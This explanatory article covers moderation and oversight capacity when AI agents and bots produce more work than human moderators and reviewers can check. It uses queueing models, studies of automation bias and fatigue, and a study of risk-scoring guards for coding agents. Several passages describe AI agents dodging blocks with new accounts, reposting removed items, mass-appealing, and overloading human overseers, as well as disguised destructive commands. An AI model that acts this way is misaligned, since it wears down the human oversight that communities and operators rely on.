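# Moderation capacity when automated agents outpace human administrators in shared online spaces

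## What is moderation capacity, and what uses it up?

*The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) defines moderation as the mechanisms that structure participation in a community "to facilitate cooperation and prevent abuse". On most sites that many users can post to or edit, some of this work falls to people who can remove content and block accounts, called moderators on forums and administrators on wikis. Moderation capacity is the amount of checking these people can do properly in a given time. Bots, programs that act through an account by fixed rules, have used up some of that capacity for many years. AI agents have also used up some of it since 2025. These are programs that rely on a language model to choose their own steps towards a goal.

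In a hypothetical case, a small wiki about local railways has a few dozen contributors and one active administrator, a volunteer who gives it two hours each evening. On an ordinary day, the administrator spends about three minutes on each of 20 edits and has an hour left for other work. Then 300 machine-made edits a day start to arrive from accounts that look like those of new contributors. They add plausible paragraphs and references. Checking them all as carefully would take another 15 hours a day, so most will go unread unless the administrator starts to skim or closes the wiki to newcomers.

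### Who does the checking

Volunteers do most of the moderation on Wikipedia and Reddit. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a 2023 filing with the state of California, describes a content policy for the whole site and separate rules for each community (a "subreddit"), written and enforced by the users who run it. Large networks also pay staff and contractors. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators under the European Union's Digital Services Act, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), but gave no context for the figure. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes social media companies that deploy fewer moderators of their own and rely more on unpaid work by their communities. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites an estimate that volunteers' moderation of Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year,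 or 2.8% of the company's 2019 revenue.

Volunteers moderate in their spare time. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators, of whom 43 spent one to five hours a week on moderating and 14 spent more than 20. Recruitment began in forums about moderating, so the typical volunteer may well spend less time on it.

A count of moderators also overstates capacity, because a few people tend to do a large share of the work. In English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation (AfC) process, experienced editors review newcomers' drafts. Lumino's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC* examined 1,009 drafts from late 2025 and found 219 reviewers, of whom 112 had reviewed a single draft. Eleven people had done about 40% of the reviews. Lumino advises companies on getting Wikipedia articles, so its complaints about inconsistent reviewers deserve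 some caution, but it has no obvious reason to distort a head count. If a handful of those 11 took a month off, the process would lose a good part of its capacity, but the number of listed reviewers would barely change.

### What one review involves

A full review has five stages: noticing the item, reading it, judging it, acting on it, and answering any appeal from its author. Reddit's moderation queue shows how much easily overlooked work each stage can involve.

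Items reach the queue when a user reports them or a filter catches them, though moderators also come across bad posts while browsing. Over 84% of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey said they at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context, such as the surrounding conversation, the author's past posts or how colleagues handled similar cases. One respondent, who moderates a community about books, uses a search engine to check whether a cover belongs to a real book.

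Moderators take longer to judge cases when the rules are ambiguous. *The Gray Area* draws on 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits over five years, and reports that moderators disputed one case in seven among themselves. In the survey, 58% said they consult fellow moderators during a review. A single abusive comment may also require several actions, such as deleting it, locking the thread and banning the user. Moderators complained that the item disappears from the queue after the first action, so they have to find it again to finish.

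An appeal requires a second review, which is often harder than the first because people with a reasonable case are more likely to object. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, writes as a moderator of AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer history questions. The team sometimes bans real people it mistakes for bots. Gilbert has seen people leave the community after such a false positive (a legitimate item or account that moderators treat as a violation). An appeals process exists to correct these mistakes, but it takes up the same volunteers' time.

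The time for one review therefore varies widely. One moderator in the survey clears a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. That pace is possible when most items are obviously fine or obviously junk, but checking a reference takes longer.

### Four quantities

Four terms describe the state of any such system. The table applies them to the invented wiki.

| Term | Meaning | Ordinary day | With 300 extra edits a day |
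|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | Items needing review that come in per unit of time | 20 a day | 320 a day |
| Review throughput | Items that reviewers can check properly per unit of time | 40 a day | 40 a day |
| Backlog | Items waiting for review | None | 280 after one day, 1,960 after a week |
| Coverage ratio | Available review time divided by the time that proper review of everything would need | 2 hours ÷ 1 hour = 2 | 2 hours ÷ 16 hours = 0.125 |

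Real arrival rates vary enormously. Discourse (2026), a maker of forum software, reported that users flagged 2,216 items on its own support forum during 2025 and automatic filters flagged another 1,648, or about 11 a day in total, which one attentive person could handle. At the other end, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected every public tweet from 21 September 2022 and counted 375 million. At ten seconds each, checking that one day's tweets would occupy 130,000 people for eight hours, so networks of this size have to let software decide which posts human moderators see.

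The coverage ratio comes from *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on patent offices, courts and peer review. The ratio is C/(V × L), where C is the reviewer time available, V is the number of items and L is the reviewer time each item needs. When the ratio is below one, either some items get no review or each gets less time than it needs, and both lower the probability d that a reviewer detects an error. If a share p of items contains an error, reviewers find the error in V × p × d items and miss it in V × p × (1 − d).

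Suppose a quarter of the 320 daily edits on the railway wiki are bad, and the administrator properly checks one edit in eight, chosen at random. On average, the administrator finds ten of the 80 bad edits and misses 70. The removal log records only the ten, so anyone who judges the wiki's health by the log will count a seventh as many bad edits as remain on the pages.

The ratio's weakness is that it depends on what counts as checking an edit "properly". An administrator who cuts each check from three minutes to 20 seconds can get through all 320 edits in under two hours. Measured by time, coverage is then complete, even though nobody has opened a reference. Naito defines L as the time needed to check at the depth the institution requires, but few volunteer communities have ever written down what depth they require.

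### Checking before and after publication

The visible effects of a shortage depend on when moderators check contributions. In prepublication moderation, a contribution stays hidden until someone approves it. In postpublication moderation, it appears immediately, and moderators remove it later if necessary. Grimmelmann points out that moderating after publication can save effort because moderators can focus on the places that need attention. However, harmful material stays visible until they get to it.

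In 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* let readers edit an editorial about the Iraq War, the way Wikipedia lets readers edit its articles. By the second day vandals were posting pornography, and the paper closed the page within 48 hours. It had copied Wikipedia's software and openness, but it lacked Wikipedia's community of people who undo damage.

Prepublication checks protect readers well. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that had adopted FlaggedRevs, a system that holds back edits from newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them. On German Wikipedia, for example, an editor becomes trusted automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. When the system started, the number of bad edits visible to readers from people without accounts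 fell by 1.78 standard deviations. The researchers found moderate side effects at most, with some sign that people without accounts took part less, although critics had expected the system to drive contributors away. All these wikis adopted it before a halt on new installations in April 2017, so the finding concerns queues of edits that arrived only as fast as people could type them.

When reviewers are scarce, a prepublication queue delays honest contributors along with everyone else, and it delays some more than others. In a Wikimedia staff analysis, *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process*, Samwalton9-WMF (2025) examined "backlog drives", in which volunteers organise to clear waiting drafts. During the November 2023 drive, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to about 31%. Reviewers attributed this to their habit of skipping long or complex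 drafts in normal weeks, which leaves good articles waiting. If they are right, a short-staffed queue is hardest on careful contributors whose work takes longest to read.

Many sites combine the two methods by screening only new accounts. This limits the queue but puts the whole delay on the people a volunteer project most needs to recruit.

### Where the load comes from

Simple bots are the oldest automated source. They follow fixed rules, so their output repeats the same link, phrase or kind of target. If a simple bot had made the 300 edits on the railway wiki, the administrator would probably see the pattern after a few edits, write one filter rule and undo the rest together. This would take perhaps 20 minutes.

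People who use AI to write more are a different case, because each text is new and a person is responsible for it. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. The evidence from Wikipedia is less clear. Samwalton9-WMF found that monthly draft submissions in 2025 were about 23% above the earlier average and monthly reviews about 25% above. The number of distinct drafts grew by only about 13%, so part of the extra work came from authors resubmitting rejected drafts. The analysis did not establish that AI caused the rise, and the share of drafts that reviewers accepted hardly changed, whereas a wave of poor machine-written drafts would have lowered it. Still, reviewers had raised concerns about AI text in 16% of the drafts in Lumino's sample.

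AI text also means that moderators have to consider whether a person wrote the content they review. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that members of such communities expect volunteer moderators to verify where content came from, and that moderators say AI text has substantially increased their workload. Neither people nor software could reliably distinguish AI text from human writing in 2023, according to *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). In the discussion thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, one forum manager describes trying AI detectors, getting too many false positives, and falling back on moderators who check by hand, which the manager calls "exhausting".

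When an AI agent acts alone, there is no person on the other end. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that plans a step, acts and observes the outcome in a loop. The loop lets the agent try a different strategy when one fails, which a fixed sequence of instructions does not.

This affects moderators in three ways. An agent can write every item afresh to suit the page, so a filter may have no shared phrase to catch and a moderator has to read each item individually. The agent can also notice when it is blocked and, if its tools allow, respond with a new account or a different style. Finally, it can write a polite, specific appeal against every removal. If the railway wiki's administrator removed 100 edits and the agent contested them all, spending five minutes on each answer would add more than eight hours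 of work.

Forum administrators already describe this sort of adaptation. In the thread *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, one administrator reports raising the reputation an account needs to start a topic. Bland AI-written replies without links then increased, apparently from accounts trying to build up the required reputation. An agent may have adapted on its own, or its operator (the person or company that runs it) may have changed a script. A moderator usually cannot tell which, and has to read the replies either way.

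### The cost asymmetry

Before language models, writing a convincing false paragraph took at least as long as checking one, so writers' time limited how much reviewers had to check. That limit has largely gone. An operator can now produce a plausible page in seconds for very little money, while a reviewer still needs minutes to judge it. Fake references widen the gap because they take no effort to invent, but the reviewer has to look up each one. *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* recounts a Wikipedia debate in which one reviewer spoke of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

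Tonneau and colleagues put the cost of moderators at $20 an hour, adjusted for purchasing power. Without that adjustment, having a person spend ten seconds on each tweet from the single day they studied would cost about $21 million. The cost to the people posting does not rise to match. Naito points out that when anyone can submit, nothing keeps the volume of submissions in line with what reviewers can check. Wiki edits are free, but submissions can surge even where there is a fee. Japan's patent office, which charges for applications, received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the number of the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

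Software can also do the checking. Grimmelmann notes that it costs a lot to set up but very little per decision, and that it works best when a decision depends on hard facts, such as how many messages an account has sent. For other kinds of questions, such as whether a branch line closed in 1962 or 1964, Grimmelmann found that more human attention generally improves decisions but costs more.

The asymmetry also doesn't depend on bad intent or bad writing. Even if all 300 daily edits to the railway wiki were correct, the administrator could not know that without checking them, and the first evening's check would still take 15 hours. According to Naito, reviewers tend to check less as errors become rarer, and they miss more of the errors that remain. An operator who sends a wiki hundreds of helpful edits a day, with no warning and nobody to answer questions, uses up its moderation capacity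 about as fast as a vandal would.

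## What happens to a review queue when actions arrive faster than people can check them?

The coverage ratio falls below one when the number of items (V) times the review time each needs (L) exceeds the available reviewer time (C). Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C.

If a forum keeps one moderator on duty around the clock, in shifts, and a proper check takes 72 seconds on average, it can check 1,200 items a day. It can keep up with 1,000 arrivals a day, but at 1,500 its moderators must either leave 300 unchecked each day or spend only about 58 seconds on each item.

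Even trained professionals make worse decisions when they have less time for each check. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

L is easy to underestimate. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes that "review time" usually means the time one reviewer takes to make one decision, but sometimes means the total across all reviewers and quality checks. Suppose one in ten items on the forum needs a second opinion that takes six minutes. L then rises from 72 to 108 seconds, and the forum can handle only 800 items a day.

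A comfortable margin may also not last long. Naito proves that if load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. At 30% annual growth, the forum would go from 1,000 arrivals a day to 1,200 in about eight months. Doubling its capacity would delay the point when load exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years.

### Delay below the limit

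Queues form well before arrivals reach the limit, because items do not come at even intervals. In the simplest model of this, the M/M/1 queue, items arrive at random and independently of each other, at a constant average rate. One reviewer takes them one at a time. Review times follow an exponential distribution with a constant average, so many reviews are short and a few are long, and they do not depend on how many items are waiting. Every item stays in the queue until the reviewer gets to it.

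Under these assumptions, the mean time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(throughput − arrival rate). With 1,000 arrivals a day on the forum, this is 1/200 of a day, or about 7 minutes. With 1,140 arrivals it is 1/60 of a day, or 24 minutes, so a 14% increase in arrivals more than triples the delay. At 1,190 arrivals it would be almost two and a half hours.

The delay rises so steeply because the moderator needs spare time to absorb clusters of arrivals. At 1,000 items a day, the moderator is idle for a sixth of the time. At 1,140, this falls to a twentieth, and the moderator can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one. Large systems behave in much the same way. In a Facebook simulation described in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), average turnaround rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds when the share of reviewers' time in use rose from 96.4% to 99.6%.

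Uneven review times make the wait longer still. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for queues with one server and any pattern of review times:

mean wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. In the M/M/1 model c² is 1, so with 1,000 arrivals an item on the forum waits an average of 5 × 72 seconds, or 6 minutes, before its check starts. If nine items in ten instead take 20 seconds and the tenth takes nine minutes, the mean review time is still 72 seconds, but the average wait rises to about 17 minutes. Real moderation queues are probably more like the second case, since review times vary so much from item to item.

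Most sites have more than one reviewer, and how they divide the work greatly affects how long items take to clear. According to Lee, Namkoong and Zeng's *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), platforms typically assign items to reviewers at random to keep workloads fair, which gives each reviewer a separate queue. Suppose ten slower moderators each handle 120 items a day, so total throughput is still 1,200. If 1,000 arrivals a day are split evenly at random among them, the mean time from arrival to completed check is 1/(120 − 100) of a day, or 72 minutes. With one shared queue it would be about 16 minutes, including 12 for the check, because nobody would sit idle while a colleague had items waiting. Sharing a queue does not raise throughput, however, so at 1,500 arrivals a day the team falls behind under either arrangement.

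### Backlog above the limit

Once arrivals exceed throughput, the formula for mean time no longer applies, because the queue never stabilizes. The backlog grows by the difference, so with 1,500 arrivals and 1,200 reviews a day, it grows by 300 items a day. The table shows the forum through a ten-day flood, after which arrivals fall back to 1,000 a day. If moderators take the oldest item first, the wait for a new item is the backlog divided by throughput.

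| Day | Items waiting | Wait for a new item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flood starts) | Almost none | Minutes |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1.25 days |
| 10 (flood ends) | 3,000 | 2.5 days |
| 15 | 2,000 | 1.7 days |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.8 days |
| 25 | Almost none | Minutes |

The moderators need 15 days to clear the backlog from the first ten, because they can review only 200 old items a day on top of the new ones. Of the 30,000 items that arrive over those 25 days, only 5,000 are part of the flood, but nearly all the other 25,000 wait longer than usual.

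Recovery is much slower for a team that was already busy. If the forum normally received 1,140 items a day, the team could check only 60 old ones a day, and the same backlog would take 50 days to clear. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* describes the same problem in computer queues, giving the example of a 30-minute surge that leaves a system with 300 minutes of work. Amazon can add machines automatically when load increases, whereas a volunteer team would have to find and train people.

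### Work that comes back

Some items return to the queue after a moderator has handled them, because authors appeal, accounts repost removed content, and readers complain about approved content. If a share q of handled items comes back each time, the total load is new arrivals/(1 − q).

Suppose q is 0.2 on the forum. The day's 1,000 new items lead to 200 returns, which lead to 40 more, then 8, and so on, for a total of 1,250. The moderators can handle only 1,200 a day, although 1,000 items a day took only 7 minutes each when none came back. The backlog grows by about 40 items a day at first, slightly less than the 50-item gap, because an item can return only after a moderator has handled it. The tipping point for this forum is a return rate of one in six.

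Shorter checks can increase the share of items that come back for another review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, longer checks catch more errors, with diminishing gains, and some missed errors return later as complaints or repairs. Each minute spent on one item also delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to minimise the total harm from errors and delays will check fewer items when the queue is long, and check those more briefly. This makes sense for each item but can make the queue longer. If the forum cuts its checks to 58 seconds to get through 1,500 items a day and a tenth of them come back, the work takes about 1,600 minutes a day, and the moderators still have only 1,440.

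The formula also assumes that an item is no more likely to return after its fifth removal than after its first. That is reasonable for people, since most eventually give up, but an AI agent may keep reposting. Suppose an agent adds ten new bad items a day to the forum's ordinary load and reposts every removed item the next day. After 20 days, the moderators face 200 reposts a day on top of the new items, which uses up their spare capacity.

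### Oldest first or newest first

During a flood, moderators have to choose which items wait. If the forum's moderators always take the oldest item first, they check every item, but the wait peaks at 2.5 days. If they take the newest first, they check 1,200 of each day's 1,500 items within minutes and leave the other 300 until the flood ends. They then work through that backlog from newest to oldest, so the earliest items wait 25 days.

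The mean wait across the 30,000 items is 1.25 days whether reviewers start with the oldest or the newest. Oldest-first review spreads the delay over nearly all the items, while newest-first review leaves 27,000 with almost no delay and 3,000 with an average delay of 12.5 days.

Whether reviewers should check the oldest or the newest actions first depends on how harm grows with delay. In *Primal-dual and dual-fitting analysis of online scheduling algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Lucarelli and Nguyen (2015) proved that, for jobs with the same importance per minute of work, oldest-first is best if each extra hour of delay does more harm than the one before, and newest-first is best if it does less. Their proof assumes that a job's harm falls gradually as the work gets done, whereas a bad post does its full harm until someone removes it. This mismatch matters little when checks take about a minute.

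Public posts usually fit the second case, because most of their readers come early. Suppose each post on the forum gets half its views on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on, and that bad posts make up a constant share of new posts. With oldest-first review, about 52% of the views of bad posts happen before a moderator reaches them, compared with about 9% with newest-first review.

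Oldest-first review works better for drafts in a prepublication queue. Nobody else can see them, so delay harms only their writers, who may put up with a wait of two days but give up after three weeks.

An attacker can also exploit newest-first review by posting one harmful item and then enough harmless material to bury it. Amazon describes a compromise for computer queues, which is to move old messages into a separate queue and work through it after catching up with the live one. A forum could do the same, provided that someone goes back to the second queue.

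### Time and audience

The size of a backlog is a poor measure of the harm it does. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, measure the expected harm of a waiting post as the probability that it breaks the rules multiplied by the views it collects before review. A backlog of 3,000 posts with 20 views each has 60,000 views in total, and a single popular post can exceed that in an afternoon. This is the reason to triage a queue by risk.

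Posts get views at different speeds on different sites. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of the time a post takes to draw half of its reactions: 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. After a wait of 2.5 days, most tweets have little audience left to protect, but most of a YouTube video's audience is still to come. Wiki pages can keep their readers for years, so old edits are still worth checking.

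On fast feeds, removing a post about a day late loses most of the benefit of removing it. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed the Facebook posts of 2,551 US news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021. Posts got 90% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) within 30 hours. In the period before the riot, the median removed post stayed up for 21 hours, and removals prevented only 21% of the posts' predicted engagement. Almost a week after the riot, a wave of 1,416 removals, mostly of older posts, prevented less than 1%. The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post, but the delay has the same effect either way.

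Later work gives similar figures. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) estimated that removing news providers' Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. Edelson told Northeastern Global News (2025) that moderation has to work as fast as the algorithm that recommends posts. Schneider and Rizoiu calculated that, in typical cases, removing harmful posts after 24 hours would prevent 13% of further harmful posts on one politically charged Twitter topic and 29% on another. The reduction was larger for the topic where each post prompted more replies and reshares, because removing a post also prevents those that would have followed.

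Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the removal of illegal content in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. Removal cut views by about 60% when the average delay was one day, and by at least 95% when the delay was under nine hours. It had no effect when the delay exceeded 46 days. The one-day figure is much higher than those from Facebook, possibly in part because the simulation deletes every reshared copy along with the original. For fast feeds, the measurements of real posts deserve more weight than the simulation.

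Using platforms' own records for 2024, Truong and colleagues estimated that the average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Review queues probably account for only part of this delay. Platforms report that they typically act within 24 hours of a notice, so much of the delay seems to come before anyone has flagged the item. A queue model leaves out that earlier period because it measures time only from when an item enters the queue.

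Some actions by AI agents can do damage that depends little on how many people see them, such as merging faulty code into a library that other programs download automatically. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, compares the expected wait for a human decision with the time in which someone can still undo the action without mounting costs. If the wait is longer, review comes too late, even when the queue is stable and every item eventually gets a decision.

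### Where floods break the model

The M/M/1 model assumes that items arrive independently, but in a raid (a sudden coordinated attack by many accounts) they arrive together. If 600 of the forum's usual 1,000 daily items arrive within one hour, the moderator, who can check 50 an hour, has 550 left at the end of it. With oldest-first review, the last of these waits another 11 hours. Clearing the queue takes about 17 hours because the day's other items keep arriving. The daily total is still within the moderator's capacity, and the model would have predicted a mean time of 7 minutes from arrival to completed review.

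Posts also arrive in clusters during ordinary discussions, because posts provoke other posts. In Schneider and Rizoiu's climate topic, the typical harmful post directly prompted 0.75 more, and each of those prompted others, which works out to an average cluster of four posts. Most of a cluster can arrive within minutes. Kingman's approximation, which Bartolucci and Vivo mention, corrects for irregular arrivals by increasing the variability factor in the waiting-time formula. It still treats the gaps between arrivals as independent, so it is likely to underestimate the delay in a raid.

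Bulk removal reduces the number of decisions moderators have to make. When Facebook deletes a page, all of its posts disappear at once, so Goldstein and colleagues had to analyse such posts separately. On the forum, suppose that the 500 extra items a day come from 20 accounts, and that a moderator can block an account and delete everything it posted in the time one ordinary check takes. The extra items then require 20 decisions a day instead of 500. With the 1,000 ordinary items, this makes 1,020 decisions, which is well within capacity, so no backlog forms.

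This works so well only if the moderator notices the pattern early. By day ten, about 1,000 of the 3,000 waiting items belong to the flood, and deleting them all at once leaves 2,000 ordinary ones, which still take ten days to clear. Bulk removal also requires the items to share a feature, such as an account, a link or a network address, and an AI agent with hundreds of accounts may leave none. A careless filter can also add to the queue, since deleting 50 honest posts along with the spam may bring in 50 appeals.

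Finally, people do not review at a constant rate. On a wiki whose only administrator works two hours each evening, an edit that arrives just after the session waits 22 hours even if the queue is empty. Facebook's engineers turned to simulation partly because the rates of arrival and review change over time. Reviewers may also hurry when they see a long queue, slow down as they tire, or leave. Small changes in speed matter most when spare capacity is small. If the forum's throughput dropped from 1,200 to 1,100 a day during the ten-day flood and stayed there, the backlog would reach 4,000 instead of 3,000, and clearing it would take 40 days instead of 15.

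## How does reviewers' judgement change under too much work?

People who have too much to review start to judge differently, but queue models usually assume that every check of a given length is equally good. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can follow and scrutiny weakens, although someone is still nominally in charge. In their account, reviewers start to trust automated output and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests for approval wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. They may then disengage and eventually lose the skills the job needs. All this can happen long before anything harmful gets through.

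Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that run their own agents, and they drew on earlier research instead of measuring reviewers themselves. A wiki administrator is in a weaker position than the overseers they describe, because the administrator did not choose the agent and usually cannot switch it off. Much of the evidence on these mechanisms comes from medicine and software development, and it is stronger for some mechanisms than others.

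### Shorter checks

Reviewers with less time can become more lenient, as Naito's patent examiners did. Effort also affects their judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If approving a comment takes one click but removing it takes three actions and an explanation, a moderator with a long queue will probably lean towards approval.

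Software developers who supervise AI agents have a similar problem, since an agent can write code much faster than they can read it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four shortcuts in how they reviewed finished work:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
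- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and parts of the code for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit". A developer can evidently read all the code without being able to judge it. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

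The developers took these shortcuts only in some cases. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while others checked prototypes less closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could do the job exhaustively. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. The interviews could not show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

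An administrator can also read the edit summary instead of the edit, or check that a reference exists without opening it. A developer can at least run the program, but the administrator of the railway wiki has no test that will fail if an article says a branch line closed in 1962 when it closed in 1964.

### Trusting the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can affect moderators whenever a spam filter or AI detector classifies content before they review it.

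*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

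Other studies have found much smaller effects, or the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Automation bias rates were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested online crowd workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their usual work. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent.

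Volunteer moderators know their communities and care about the outcome, so they may resist a wrong verdict better than crowd workers do. But the radiologists were also experts on a familiar task, and many of them still followed bad advice. The radiology experiment compared right and wrong suggestions, not light and heavy workloads, so it cannot show that a heavier workload makes the bias worse. The annotation experiment gives some reason to expect that it would, since disagreeing with a filter takes effort.

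People can also overlook problems that a machine fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have seen this in aviation and task monitoring. On a busy forum, moderators who review only the posts a filter flags may never look at the ones it passed.

### Fatigue and disengagement

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is mentally demanding and eventually makes later decisions worse. Accounts of overload often assume it, but the evidence is mixed. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for it in the judgements of staff at a national telephone service that assesses callers' medical needs, and found no sign of it. They also criticised the earlier evidence, most of which comes from patterns in old records that researchers analysed without registering a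 plan beforehand.

Research on medical alerts gives some support to the idea that people become less vigilant when they have too much to review. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and could not establish cause, since nurses on busier wards might get more alerts and also have less time for each.

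*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload from the amount and difficulty of the work, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A simple bot that posts the same link 500 times might desensitise a moderator, while an AI agent that writes 500 different posts is more likely to overload them. Staff at a telephone service hear a new person with a new problem on every call, so findings about them may not apply to a moderator approving the 300th similar edit.

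Disengagement is hard to tell apart from efficiency. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suggest that the developers had given agents such small tasks that checking the result was enough, though the habit could also be a sign of disengagement. An expert moderator who recognises obvious spam in four seconds and a bored one who approves everything in four seconds would have the same review times.

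### When more review makes oversight worse

If reviewers do tire, sending them more items could let more harm through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explored this possibility with a "guard", a program that gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets actions below a threshold go ahead and sends the others to a human reviewer.

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set was deliberately difficult, with 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as an encoded command to delete files. Another 12 looked alarming but were harmless. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to escalate practically all the safe ones too, and a stronger language model improved its scores only modestly. Turan treated wrongly allowing one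 action from the "blocked" group as 50 times as bad as one unnecessary escalation. At that ratio, and with a reviewer who never tires or errs, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

To see how far reviewers might disagree about risk, Turan had three "personas" label the same actions. These were not people. They were a language model's answers in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52:

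kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. If two reviewers would agree on 40% of items by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed on about 71%. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for how risky an action is. That may be true, but the three roles were designed to differ, so their kappa is weak evidence of how often human reviewers would disagree.

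The tiring reviewer is also simulated. The model gives the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews so far − C)

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring, and reliability stays at 1 until then. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 items, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th item and 20% by the 65th, where it stays. Turan then varied the share of actions the guard escalated.

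| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the guard escalates a larger share of actions to the reviewer. A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through itself, but too many escalations tire the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions.

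The inverted U in this model depends on the guard's ability to pick out harmless actions as well as on reviewers' fatigue, though Turan describes it as a direct consequence of assuming that reviewers tire. Even the most tired reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, so if the guard's scores were no better than chance, each extra escalation would add to the expected number of catches and escalating everything would be best. Catches peak because the guard has some ability to pick out harmless actions, and reviewing those uses up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later. Holding posts back from moderators would not help in this way on a site whose filter cannot tell good posts from bad.

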